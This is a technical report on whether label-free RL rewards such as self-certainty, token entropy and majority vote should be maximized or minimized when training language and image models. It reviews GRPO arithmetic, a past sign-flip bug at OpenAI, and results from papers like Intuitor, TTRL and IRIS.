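# Whether to Maximize or Minimize a Label-Free Reward

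## What the sign of a label-free reward is

A label-free reward is a score used to train an AI model without an answer key or a human judge. Most such rewards are intrinsic, meaning they come from the model being trained. Examples include how confident the model was while writing a response and how often its separate attempts at a question end in the same answer. These rewards are attractive because they avoid the time and expense of collecting human ratings, having experts write solutions to hard mathematics problems, or building test suites to grade generated programs. The model's confidence, for example, is available with every response.

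The sign of a label-free reward determines whether training maximizes or minimizes the score. Researchers have to choose the sign, and they have made opposite choices. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on mathematics by rewarding confidence. *IRIS* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators with the negative of the same confidence measure as the reward. Both papers report gains.

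### How a reward changes a model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. (Some image generators work the same way, with tokens that encode parts of a picture.) At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually give different responses, and each possible response has some probability under the model.

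Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model writes responses, each response gets a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better-scoring responses more likely. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the standard formula for the direction of the update:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\right]$$

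Here $q$ is the prompt, $o$ is the response, and $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that response. The gradient on the right points in the direction that makes the response more likely. The factor in front of it, $\hat A$, is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to give the response, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the advantage is zero, the response has no effect on this term.

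An advantage needs a baseline, because a reward of 16 is neither high nor low until there is something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them all, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

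$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the basic version, every token of a response receives that response's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses per question, while Zhao and colleagues used groups of 7 in their mathematics runs. Two other parts of the method restrain the update. Clipping limits how much a single step can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

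This arithmetic is the same wherever the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* warns that training methods of this family "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function", although even a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning contained about 20% wrong annotations. Zhao and colleagues removed the need for labels by keeping the algorithm and replacing only the reward for a correct answer with a confidence score.

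### Four signals and one convention

Several quantities can go into that slot. In their definitions, $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size.

**Token entropy** measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. At one position it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

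and a response's score is usually the average over its positions. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and reaches its maximum, $\log|\mathcal V|$, when every token is equally likely. Low entropy means high confidence.

**Self-certainty** is the average KL divergence of the model's next-token distribution from the uniform distribution $U$, with $U$ as the first argument. The formula in Zhao and colleagues is

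$$\mathrm{SC}(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\sum_{v \in \mathcal V}\log\big(|\mathcal V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

It is zero for a uniform distribution and grows as the model rules tokens out. High self-certainty means high confidence.

**Sequence log-probability** looks only at the tokens the model actually drew:

$$\ell(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log p_t(o_t)$$

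Entropy and self-certainty depend on the whole distribution at each position, regardless of which token is sampled. Sequence log-probability drops when the model samples an unlikely token. Without the division by length, it would be $-100$ for a 200-token response averaging $-0.5$ per token and $-50$ for a 100-token response with the same average, so the reward would favor shorter responses.

**The majority-vote reward** ignores probabilities and compares final answers across the group. If $a_i$ is the answer at the end of response $i$,

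$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer in the group}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The name is slightly inaccurate, since the top answer need not have more than half the votes. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and answers 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once. The four responses that answer 12 get a reward of 1 and an advantage of $+1$; the others get a reward of 0 and an advantage of $-1$. If all eight agreed, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

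The first three signals are all called confidence, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) treats minimizing entropy as functionally similar to maximizing self-certainty. The two measures are similar but not equivalent, because they can disagree about which of two distributions is more confident. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. A model that gives them probabilities 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.59 (with natural logarithms) and a self-certainty of 0.90. A model that gives them 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.79 and a self-certainty of 1.27. The first model is more confident by entropy, which matches intuition, since the second splits most of its probability between two tokens. The second is more confident by self-certainty, because that measure weights all tokens equally and the second model gives two of them a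 probability of only 0.01. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant at any given position, so the irrelevant tokens have a lot of influence on self-certainty.

None of these numbers is a probability of being correct. Yang and colleagues state that a likely completion need not be correct, and that neither sequence likelihood nor entropy should be treated as a probability of correctness without further calibration.

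Papers describe the direction of a label-free reward inconsistently. "Minimizing entropy", "a negative entropy reward" and "maximizing self-certainty" all reward confidence, while "an entropy bonus" and "negative self-certainty" both reward the lack of it, so the word "negative" appears in names for both directions. This report calls a reward positive if it rewards confidence or agreement and negative if it rewards the lack of them, whatever signs appear in the formula.

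| Signal | Positive sign | Negative sign |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Lower entropy earns more | Higher entropy earns more |
| Self-certainty | Higher self-certainty earns more | Lower self-certainty earns more |
| Sequence log-probability | Likelier responses earn more | Less likely responses earn more |
| Majority vote | The most common answer earns more | All other answers earn more |

### What each sign does to four responses

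Suppose a model writes four responses to one prompt, with self-certainty scores of 14, 15, 16 and 19. The mean is 16, so the deviations are $-2$, $-1$, $0$ and $3$. Their squares average 3.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.87. With the positive sign, the advantages are the deviations divided by the standard deviation, or about $-1.07$, $-0.53$, $0$ and $1.60$. With the negative sign, the rewards are $-14$, $-15$, $-16$ and $-19$. The standard deviation stays the same and every advantage is negated. If the first two responses are the correct ones, they get positive advantages only with the negative sign.

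| Response | Self-certainty | Correct? | Advantage, positive sign | Advantage, negative sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | Yes | −1.07 | +1.07 |
| 2 | 15 | Yes | −0.53 | +0.53 |
| 3 | 16 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 19 | No | +1.60 | −1.60 |

With the positive sign, the only response that gains is a wrong one, and both correct responses lose. The negative sign does the reverse.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model initially gives each of the four responses a probability of one quarter, so it is right half the time, and training multiplies each probability by $e$ to the power of the advantage, then rescales them to sum to one. The exponential form is a reasonable stand-in. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives it as the optimum for a reward combined with a KL penalty, where the size of the penalty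 sets the exponent's scale. The positive sign takes the model from 50% correct to about 13%, and the negative sign takes it to about 79%. If responses 3 and 4 had been the correct ones, the same two updates would have given 87% and 21%.

So the right sign depends only on how the scores correlate with quality among responses to the same prompt, which the four scores alone cannot show. Of any two responses in a group, the one with the higher reward always gets the higher advantage. The gaps between scores determine how much training raises or lowers each response's probability, but adding 100 to all four scores would change nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, likewise explains that GRPO's advantage measures only how a response compares with the others the model wrote for that prompt.

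A correlation between confidence and correctness across questions therefore doesn't show whether to maximize or minimize confidence. For example, if every response to an easy question scores between 20 and 22 and is correct, and every response to a hard question scores between 12 and 14 and is wrong, confidence predicts correctness perfectly across the two questions. But GRPO subtracts each group's mean, about 21 for the easy question and about 13 for the hard one, which removes that relationship. The model is still pushed toward the more confident responses within each group, even though they are no more likely to be correct than the others.

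Some of the published reasoning for the positive sign is of this kind. Zhao and colleagues motivate their reward partly by observing that language models are less confident on difficult problems and unfamiliar tasks, which is a difference between prompts. They also cite earlier work by Kang and colleagues that does bear on the sign, because it found self-certainty useful for picking good answers out of several candidates.

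Within-group concordance is a convenient measure of how well the signal's ranking matches the quality of the responses. Among all pairs of responses to the same prompt in which one is better than the other, it is the share in which the signal ranks the better one higher. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average. The table above has four such pairs (each correct response against each wrong one). Self-certainty ranks the wrong response higher in all four, so its concordance is 0, and negating the signal raises it to 1.

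### Where the two signs come from

Machine learning had a tradition for each sign long before anyone trained a language model on its own confidence.

The tradition behind the positive sign comes from semi-supervised learning, where a classifier has a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed training such a classifier to fit the labels while also keeping the entropy of its predictions on the unlabeled examples low. In simplified form, the classifier maximizes

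$$C = L_{\text{labeled}} - \lambda\, H_{\text{unlabeled}}$$

where $L$ is the fit to the labels, $H$ is the entropy, and $\lambda$ sets how much the entropy counts. A classifier is uncertain about points near its decision boundary. Penalizing uncertainty therefore moves the boundary out of crowded regions and into the gaps between clusters, which helps if the clusters are the classes.

The two researchers acknowledged this condition, writing that there is "no such thing like a universally relevant prior" and that it makes sense to expect unlabeled data to help when the classes are well separated. On synthetic data made of two clouds of points, one per class, the method cut the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%. They then deliberately broke the assumption by redrawing the true boundary through the middle of each cloud. Minimizing entropy did not do the harm expected here, because they chose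 $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-out labeled examples, and the chosen value was close to zero. The resulting classifier was about as good as one trained on the labels alone.

The labels in that experiment were used both to train the classifier and to choose how much to trust its confidence. He and colleagues trace today's confidence rewards back to this work, through methods that adapt image classifiers to new data at test time. A purely label-free reward keeps the entropy term but has no held-out labels to check whether it should be turned off. Even in the original experiment, that check could not have reversed the term's sign, because $\lambda$ was defined so that it could not be negative.

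The other tradition raises entropy. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) minimize entropy when fine-tuning on worked solutions, but they note in *Entropy Regularization* that entropy penalties have almost always had the opposite sign to theirs. Some supervised methods penalize overconfident predictions. Reinforcement learning often adds an entropy bonus to sustain exploration, because an agent that settles on one action early will never find out whether another earns more reward.

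These two habits are compatible because they answer different questions. Minimizing entropy on unlabeled data relies on an assumption about where the boundaries between classes lie. The exploration bonus is a search tactic added to a reward that already measures success, so using it doesn't require believing that uncertain actions are better. Both can operate in the same run. Ziegler and colleagues observe that their KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus, and Zhao and colleagues keep a small KL penalty while rewarding confidence. Neither entropy minimization nor the exploration bonus covers the case where confidence is the entire reward, so citing one of them does not settle the sign.

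### A sign error at OpenAI

A model trained on a reward with the wrong sign can still write fluent text. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were fine-tuning GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive and happy tone. Their reward was not label-free, because it came from a second model trained on people's choices of the best of four continuations. A code refactor flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and by the team's account the model kept writing natural language while optimizing for the opposite of what people wanted. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The team, who called the result "maximally bad output", were asleep during training and discovered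 the problem after it had finished.

They suggested afterwards that any labeler should be able to stop a training run, as Toyota workers can stop the production line. A run with a label-free reward may have no labelers to stop it. The mistake is also likely to be less obvious, because a model that has learned to prefer its less accurate solutions to algebra problems looks much like any other model until somebody checks the answers.

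### Three faults that look alike

When training on a label-free reward makes a model worse, the sign is an obvious suspect, but it is only one of three.

A reward has the *wrong sign* when its signal carries information about quality but the reward uses it backwards. The table of four responses under the positive sign is a pure example. Concordance is well below 0.5 for the reward as used, and negating the reward corrects the problem.

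*A signal that carries no information* has a concordance near 0.5, and negating it doesn't change that. Training on it can still do harm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes the updates less likely to cancel out over many prompts. Scores of 15.00, 15.01, 15.02 and 15.05 produce exactly the same advantages as 14, 15, 16 and 19, so a negligible difference in confidence can change the model as much as a large one. If the small differences are random, the model drifts in no consistent direction. If they follow a confound, a property such as length that shifts the signal without improving the response, the model learns the confound. Both signs are then bad choices, since one might train the model to be terse and the other to ramble.

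*A correct sign pushed too far* is the case where the signal ranks the original model's responses usefully and accuracy rises at first, but continued training on the same reward lowers it again. He and colleagues found this rise and fall in every intrinsic reward method they trained with on mathematics, though the fall came at different times. A concordance measured before training applies to the responses the model was writing then, and training changes both the responses and the model's confidence in them. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found that training on confidence in programming tasks raised it for correct and incorrect programs alike. This narrowed the gap between them and made confidence less useful for telling them apart. In such a run, stopping sooner would have kept the early gains that flipping the sign at the outset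 would have lost.

A wrong sign, a correct sign pushed too far, and an uninformative signal can all end a bad run with the reward climbing and accuracy down. The start of the accuracy curve is more useful for telling them apart. A wrong sign should reduce accuracy from the first updates, while a correct sign pushed too far produces a real gain before the loss. An uninformative signal is the hardest to recognize because a confound can briefly improve accuracy, for instance when shorter responses fit within a length limit that longer ones overran.

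## The case for rewarding confidence and agreement

The argument for maximizing the reward begins with the premise that a capable language model already gives good solutions a fair amount of probability before any reinforcement learning. It may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so it lacks consistency. If it also tends to be more confident during its good attempts, rewarding confidence can favor those attempts without anyone marking the answers.

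Another argument for rewarding agreement among samples is that a problem with a numerical answer has one right answer and many wrong ones, so wrong attempts may disagree with each other. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer then appears in only 7% of attempts, so the most common answer is right even though most attempts are wrong. The argument fails if the errors cluster, for example when a misleading question leads most attempts to the same wrong answer.

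*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that confidence and accuracy go together often enough for rewarding confidence to help on balance. It compares the model to a student in an exam who cannot look anything up and keeps revising an answer until it feels safe. The paper acknowledges that a model can be confidently wrong, and that this could make the method fail catastrophically.

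They checked this on untrained models by correlating low entropy in different parts of the response with accuracy. The correlation was strongest near the end of the response and much weaker near the beginning. It was also low for the tokens of the final answer alone, possibly because by then the model is only copying a number it has already worked out. These correlations are over whole datasets, so they may partly reflect differences between easy and hard questions, which GRPO ignores.

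### Training without answers

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with their method, Intuitor, provide the cleanest comparison with labels, because the labeled and label-free runs differ only in the reward. Both runs start from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, and train on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, the original model scores 54.4%, compared with 63.6% after training on the true answers and 61.2% after training on self-certainty. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the original model scores 67.3%, the labeled run 82.6% and the self-certainty run 79.2%. On both tests, rewarding confidence produced about three quarters of the gain from labels. A run with the majority-vote reward matches the labeled run on MATH500 and comes within a point of it on GSM8K.

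None of these runs trained on programming, yet self-certainty raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a test of code generation, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on the true answers lowered it slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their reward generalizes better because it covers the whole response and not only the final answer. This advantage looks fragile, since it vanished when they removed the KL penalty, and with a 7-billion-parameter model, the run trained on true answers scored higher, at 20.0% against 19.0%.

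The mathematics results held up better across models. Under the original recipe, the 7-billion-parameter model solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one. After the team simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses, the labeled and label-free runs tied at 75.0% on MATH500. Intuitor also came within two points of the labeled run on a Llama model from Meta, and within a fraction of a point on OLMo-2, whose training data is public. Later work, including *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), questions whether self-certainty can sustain such gains over longer training.

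Rewarding low entropy gives similar results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced EM-RL, a method whose only reward is negative entropy. On Qwen-7B, it matched or beat GRPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO, both of which used 60,000 labeled examples. In a separate experiment, they lowered the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter model's predictions while it was answering, and the model matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Because this experiment involved no training, its result supports their view that the model already had the ability.

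RENT, the method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, also rewards low token entropy. They tested it on five benchmarks with six models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. Except on GSM8K, they trained each model on the test questions, without the answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for high-school students. They did not train a version with labels, and they concede that their method does not match training with true answers.

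The largest gains come from majority voting. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on unlabeled test questions, which they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model wrote 64 responses to each question, the most common answer served as the label, and the model trained on 32 of the responses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH500, majority voting came close to the accuracy the model reached when trained on the test's true answers, which is roughly the most any reward could achieve there.

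| Method | Reward | Model | Result | Comparison with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500: 54.4% to 61.2% | GRPO with true answers: 63.6% |
| EM-RL | Negative entropy | Qwen-7B | Gains in mathematics, physics and coding | As good as or better than GRPO and RLOO with 60,000 labels |
| RENT | Negative token entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500: 76.2% to 82.3% | No labeled run |
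| TTRL | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500: 46.7% to 83.4% | Close to training on the true test answers |

### How much of the gain is better reasoning

Some of these improvements are too large to come from better mathematical ability alone. Training with Intuitor raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1%. The original model had responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so most of the gain came from learning to give coherent answers.

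TTRL shows a less obvious case of the same thing. Zuo and colleagues split MATH500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Before training, the model scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 22.3% on the hardest. A model limited by its mathematical ability would have done much better on the easy problems. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072, and training cut them to 624. After training, it scored 71.2% on the easiest level and 39.2% on the hardest. The team takes the smaller gain on hard problems as a sign that the method depends on prior knowledge. That seems right, but much of the gain on easy problems probably came from the model no longer rambling.

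Prabhudesai and colleagues tested for this by training with two other rewards, one for correct formatting alone and one of 0 or 1 assigned at random. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average over the five benchmarks was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with either of these rewards, and 57.7% with RENT. About a third of RENT's improvement on this model can therefore be achieved without measuring confidence. The remaining two thirds is good evidence for rewarding confidence, since the random reward controls for the effects of training itself. However, Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B.

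It is less clear which confidence measure to use than whether to maximize or minimize it. Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding low entropy drove their 1.5-billion-parameter model to print the same character whatever the prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that low entropy worked slightly better than self-certainty or majority voting. Low entropy's lead came mostly from the AIME, which has 30 questions, and without it majority voting is marginally ahead. Zhao and colleagues started with a base model that already tended to repeat itself, while Prabhudesai and colleagues started with models already tuned to follow instructions.

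### The arithmetic of majority voting

He and colleagues worked out what the majority-vote reward does to a model's probabilities. Their objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model as it stood before the update, so a larger $\beta$ means a more cautious update. The optimum multiplies the probability of every response that has the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and rescales everything to sum to one. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer, its new value is

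$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

In other words, each update multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the model gives its most likely answer to a question with probability 0.40 and its second most likely with probability 0.35. The denominator is $0.40 \times 2.718 + 0.60 = 1.687$. After one update, the probability of the most likely answer rises to $1.087/1.687 = 0.64$, and that of the second falls to $0.35/1.687 = 0.21$. The next update starts from these probabilities.

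| Answer | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All others | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Accuracy on this question doubles in two updates if the most common answer is right, but falls from 35% to 10% if the second answer is right. The formula doesn't depend on correctness, so each answer's share changes by the same amount in both cases. Real training takes a gradient step only partway toward each optimum, so the shares move in the same direction but more slowly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the harmful case in TTRL, where a wrong but popular answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round.

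Zuo and colleagues reply that a reward can be correct even when the majority answer is wrong, which they call a "Lucky Hit". On the 2024 AIME, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Most wrong responses differed from the wrong majority answer, so they still got a reward of 0.

That 92% overstates how safe the reward is. Suppose 10 of 64 responses share a wrong answer, 4 are correct, and the other 50 are scattered across different wrong answers. The reward is correct for those 50 responses, or 78% of the group. But GRPO gives each of the 10 responses that share an answer an advantage of about $+2.32$ and every other response, including the 4 correct ones, about $-0.43$, so this group reinforces only a wrong answer.

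### Convergence on the first majority

In their main theorem, He and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, repeating the update makes the probability of the initial majority answer converge to 1. The model can still vary its wording and reasoning, because responses that reach the majority answer keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model. If every update reached its optimum, the total probability of the other answers would eventually be multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ with each update, or about 0.37 when $\beta = 1$.

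The first assumption is that the majority answer never changes. This is plausible with many samples, but He and colleagues normally use 8 per question. In the example above, the second answer would get more votes than the first in about 36% of groups of 8, compared with about 3% of groups of 1,024. When a model gives two answers almost equally often, its early updates can therefore reinforce different answers to the same question.

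The second assumption is that every update makes progress. The theorem states only that the majority answer's probability strictly increases, which is not enough, since a probability can keep rising and still level off at 0.6. The proof uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum.

The convergence also depends on the anchor for the KL penalty moving along with the model, as it does in the derivation. If the anchor were always the original model, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.64 however long training went on. Even then, a weak penalty would give little protection. With $\beta = 0.005$, the weight Zhao and colleagues used by default, the formula multiplies the odds by $e^{200}$.

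He and colleagues tested the assumptions by training on four MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the probability. After 50 steps they all had more than 98%, and none had lost its lead. In another experiment, they used sequence log-probability as the reward and trained on each of 25 problems separately. Training changed whether the model's most likely response was correct on only 3 of them. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

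Zuo and colleagues report that a trained model can beat the original model's majority vote. On AMC, an easier competition than the AIME, single responses from a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model were over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote among 16 responses. Training must have changed the majority answer on some questions, because a model that always settled on its first majority answer could not beat the original vote.

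The likely explanation is that the theorem treats each question in isolation, while real training updates one set of parameters on many questions, so what the model learns on one can overturn a wrong majority on another. He and colleagues saw something like this when they trained on six problems separately. The highest-reward response was mostly wrong on each of the six, yet two other problems went from wrong to right. This is weak evidence, because only two problems improved and the reward already tended to favor correct responses on both. Still, this transfer is the best reason to think that the positive sign can do more than make a model commit to its first guess.

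### What the "sign factor" means

He and colleagues also fit most intrinsic rewards into one formula, which includes a "sign factor" $\sigma$ that is $+1$ for some rewards and $-1$ for others. Despite its name, the factor does not determine whether training favors confidence or uncertainty. The formula is

$$r = \psi\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} H(q_i, \pi_i)\right), \qquad H(q,\pi) = -\sum_v q(v)\log \pi(v)$$

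Here $\pi_i$ is the model's distribution at position $i$, $q_i$ is an "anchor" distribution to compare it with, $I$ is the set of positions, and $\psi$ is an increasing function. The cross-entropy $H(q,\pi)$ is large when the model gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under the anchor.

Self-certainty uses the uniform distribution as its anchor, with $\sigma = +1$. Token entropy uses the model's own distribution, which turns the cross-entropy into ordinary entropy, with $\sigma = -1$. In the earlier example, where a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the cross-entropy is 2.29 with the uniform anchor and 0.59 with the model's own distribution. A completely unsure model scores 1.39 on both. Confidence raises the first number and lowers the second, so the opposite signs of $\sigma$ make both rewards increase with confidence.

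Every reward in the framework has a positive sign, but the framework contains no argument for choosing a positive sign over a negative one. The theorem covers only majority voting. He et al. sketch an extension to rewards that increase with a response's probability, and they note that self-certainty needs a separate analysis because it does not always increase with that probability.

### The objection from power sampling

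If these rewards work by sharpening the model, then sharpening it more precisely should work better. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) tested this in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* and found only modest gains that depend on the model.

Their target is the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Earlier researchers had reported strong results from approximating this distribution while the model answers, with no training. Talwar and colleagues found that these approximations are poor. One method keeps 64 partial responses as it generates, but those remaining at the end had only six distinct beginnings among them, and increasing $\alpha$ barely changed the output. In practice, such methods search for high-probability responses and discard the rest.

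The team then trained models to match the power distribution directly. The reward was the original model's log-probability for the whole response, so this too is a label-free reward with a positive sign. They compared it with ordinary sampling, with a low temperature (which sharpens each next-token distribution separately), and with drawing several low-temperature responses and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability. The MATH500 scores, with $\alpha = 4$, were:

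| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Likeliest of several | Trained to match the power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 63.1% | 67.2% | Failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 38.9% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 43.6% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed into very short responses, the usual risk when log-probability is not divided by length. On the instruction-tuned Qwen model, faithful sharpening was the best method and raised the GPQA score from 35.9% to 41.0%. On Phi, a small model from Microsoft, faithful sharpening did no better than picking the most likely response. Talwar and colleagues conclude that power sampling helps because it selects responses to which the model already assigns high probability, and that matching the power distribution accurately generally adds little.

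This weakens the case for sharpening as far as possible, but it supports the positive sign. Picking the likeliest of several responses to a question can help only if likelihood is related to quality among those responses, which is the comparison GRPO makes. Compared with low temperature alone, picking the likeliest response added between 1.6 and 4.1 points on MATH500 for all three models. On GPQA, it added about a point for the two Qwen models and lowered Phi's score by 0.7 points. Likelihood therefore seems to be a positive but weak signal of quality in mathematics, and it is close to useless for Phi on science questions.

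The results also make the training gains reported earlier harder to interpret. Lowering the temperature alone raised Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 63.1%, so a model trained to be more confident may score higher only because its sampling is less noisy. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most likely next token, both before and after training. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.8, and Zuo and colleagues used 0.6 in their main experiments, so lowering the temperature without training may produce some of the gains they reported.

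Talwar and colleagues also measured how often at least one of many attempts at a question succeeds. Strong sharpening lowered this rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as expected from a model that repeats itself more. Mild sharpening, with $\alpha = 1.5$, raised it when the number of attempts was large, apparently by eliciting correct solutions that the original model rarely produced.

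## The case for rewarding uncertainty

The arguments for rewarding confidence suit problems with one right answer. A request for a picture of a cat or a poem about the sea has many good answers, and no single one should get most of the probability. The output a model is most confident about may be the plainest or most typical one, because such outputs are easy to predict, in which case rewarding confidence would make the model's outputs duller.

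The effect is easiest to see in image generators that produce a picture patch by patch, as a sequence of tokens. After several patches of clear sky, the next patch is probably more sky, whereas the next patch of a crowded bookshelf could hold almost anything. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) found higher token entropy in complex regions than in simple ones. A picture of a cat against a blank wall will therefore tend to score higher on confidence than one of the same cat against a busier background, whichever people prefer. GRPO's baseline does not remove this bias, because pictures generated from the same prompt share a baseline. For image models that work by removing noise, *CANDOR* (2026) also finds that confidence mostly tracks simplicity, although *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) reports gains from rewarding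 confidence.

### IRIS

Chen and colleagues first looked at how self-certainty changes when models are trained on external rewards. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a reward for correct answers, its self-certainty rose. They also trained Janus-Pro-1B, an image generator from DeepSeek, on the average score from four outside models: a predictor of human preferences, an object detector, a model that answers questions about pictures, and a model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt. Its self-certainty on image tokens fell. The team concluded that good pictures come from a less confident model, so they rewarded lower self-certainty.

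Their method, IRIS, has Janus-Pro write a short description of the picture before drawing it. The reward is the negative of self-certainty, added up over the tokens of both the description and the image:

$$r(o) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

For each of 553 prompts, the model wrote eight descriptions and drew one image from each, and GRPO compared the eight results. Training ran for 800 steps with a KL penalty of weight 0.01.

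On the 1-billion-parameter model, the team reports relative gains of 13.3% on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether objects have the right colors, shapes and positions, and 28.8% on WISE, which tests prompts that require world knowledge. On TIIF-Bench, which tests instruction following, the reported gains were 10.7% for short prompts and 4.2% for long ones. The scores in the paper's tables imply slightly larger gains on WISE and TIIF-Bench. The table below compares IRIS with T2I-R1, the same generator trained on all four external rewards.

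| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | IRIS | Four external rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench | 1B | 0.334 | 0.378 | 0.379 |
| WISE | 1B | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| TIIF-Bench, short | 1B | 0.503 | 0.566 | 0.560 |
| TIIF-Bench, long | 1B | 0.542 | 0.568 | 0.556 |
| T2I-CompBench | 7B | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.399 |
| WISE | 7B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| TIIF-Bench, short | 7B | 0.620 | 0.626 | 0.625 |
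| TIIF-Bench, long | 7B | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.617 |

For the small model, a reward that needs no outside judge did about as well as four judges together. Human evaluation gave a similar result. Fifteen evaluators chose the best of three pictures for each of 100 prompts, and picked IRIS 45% of the time, T2I-R1 42% and the original model 13%. However, the team used WISE scores to choose which checkpoints of the two trained models to show, so labels played some part in that comparison.

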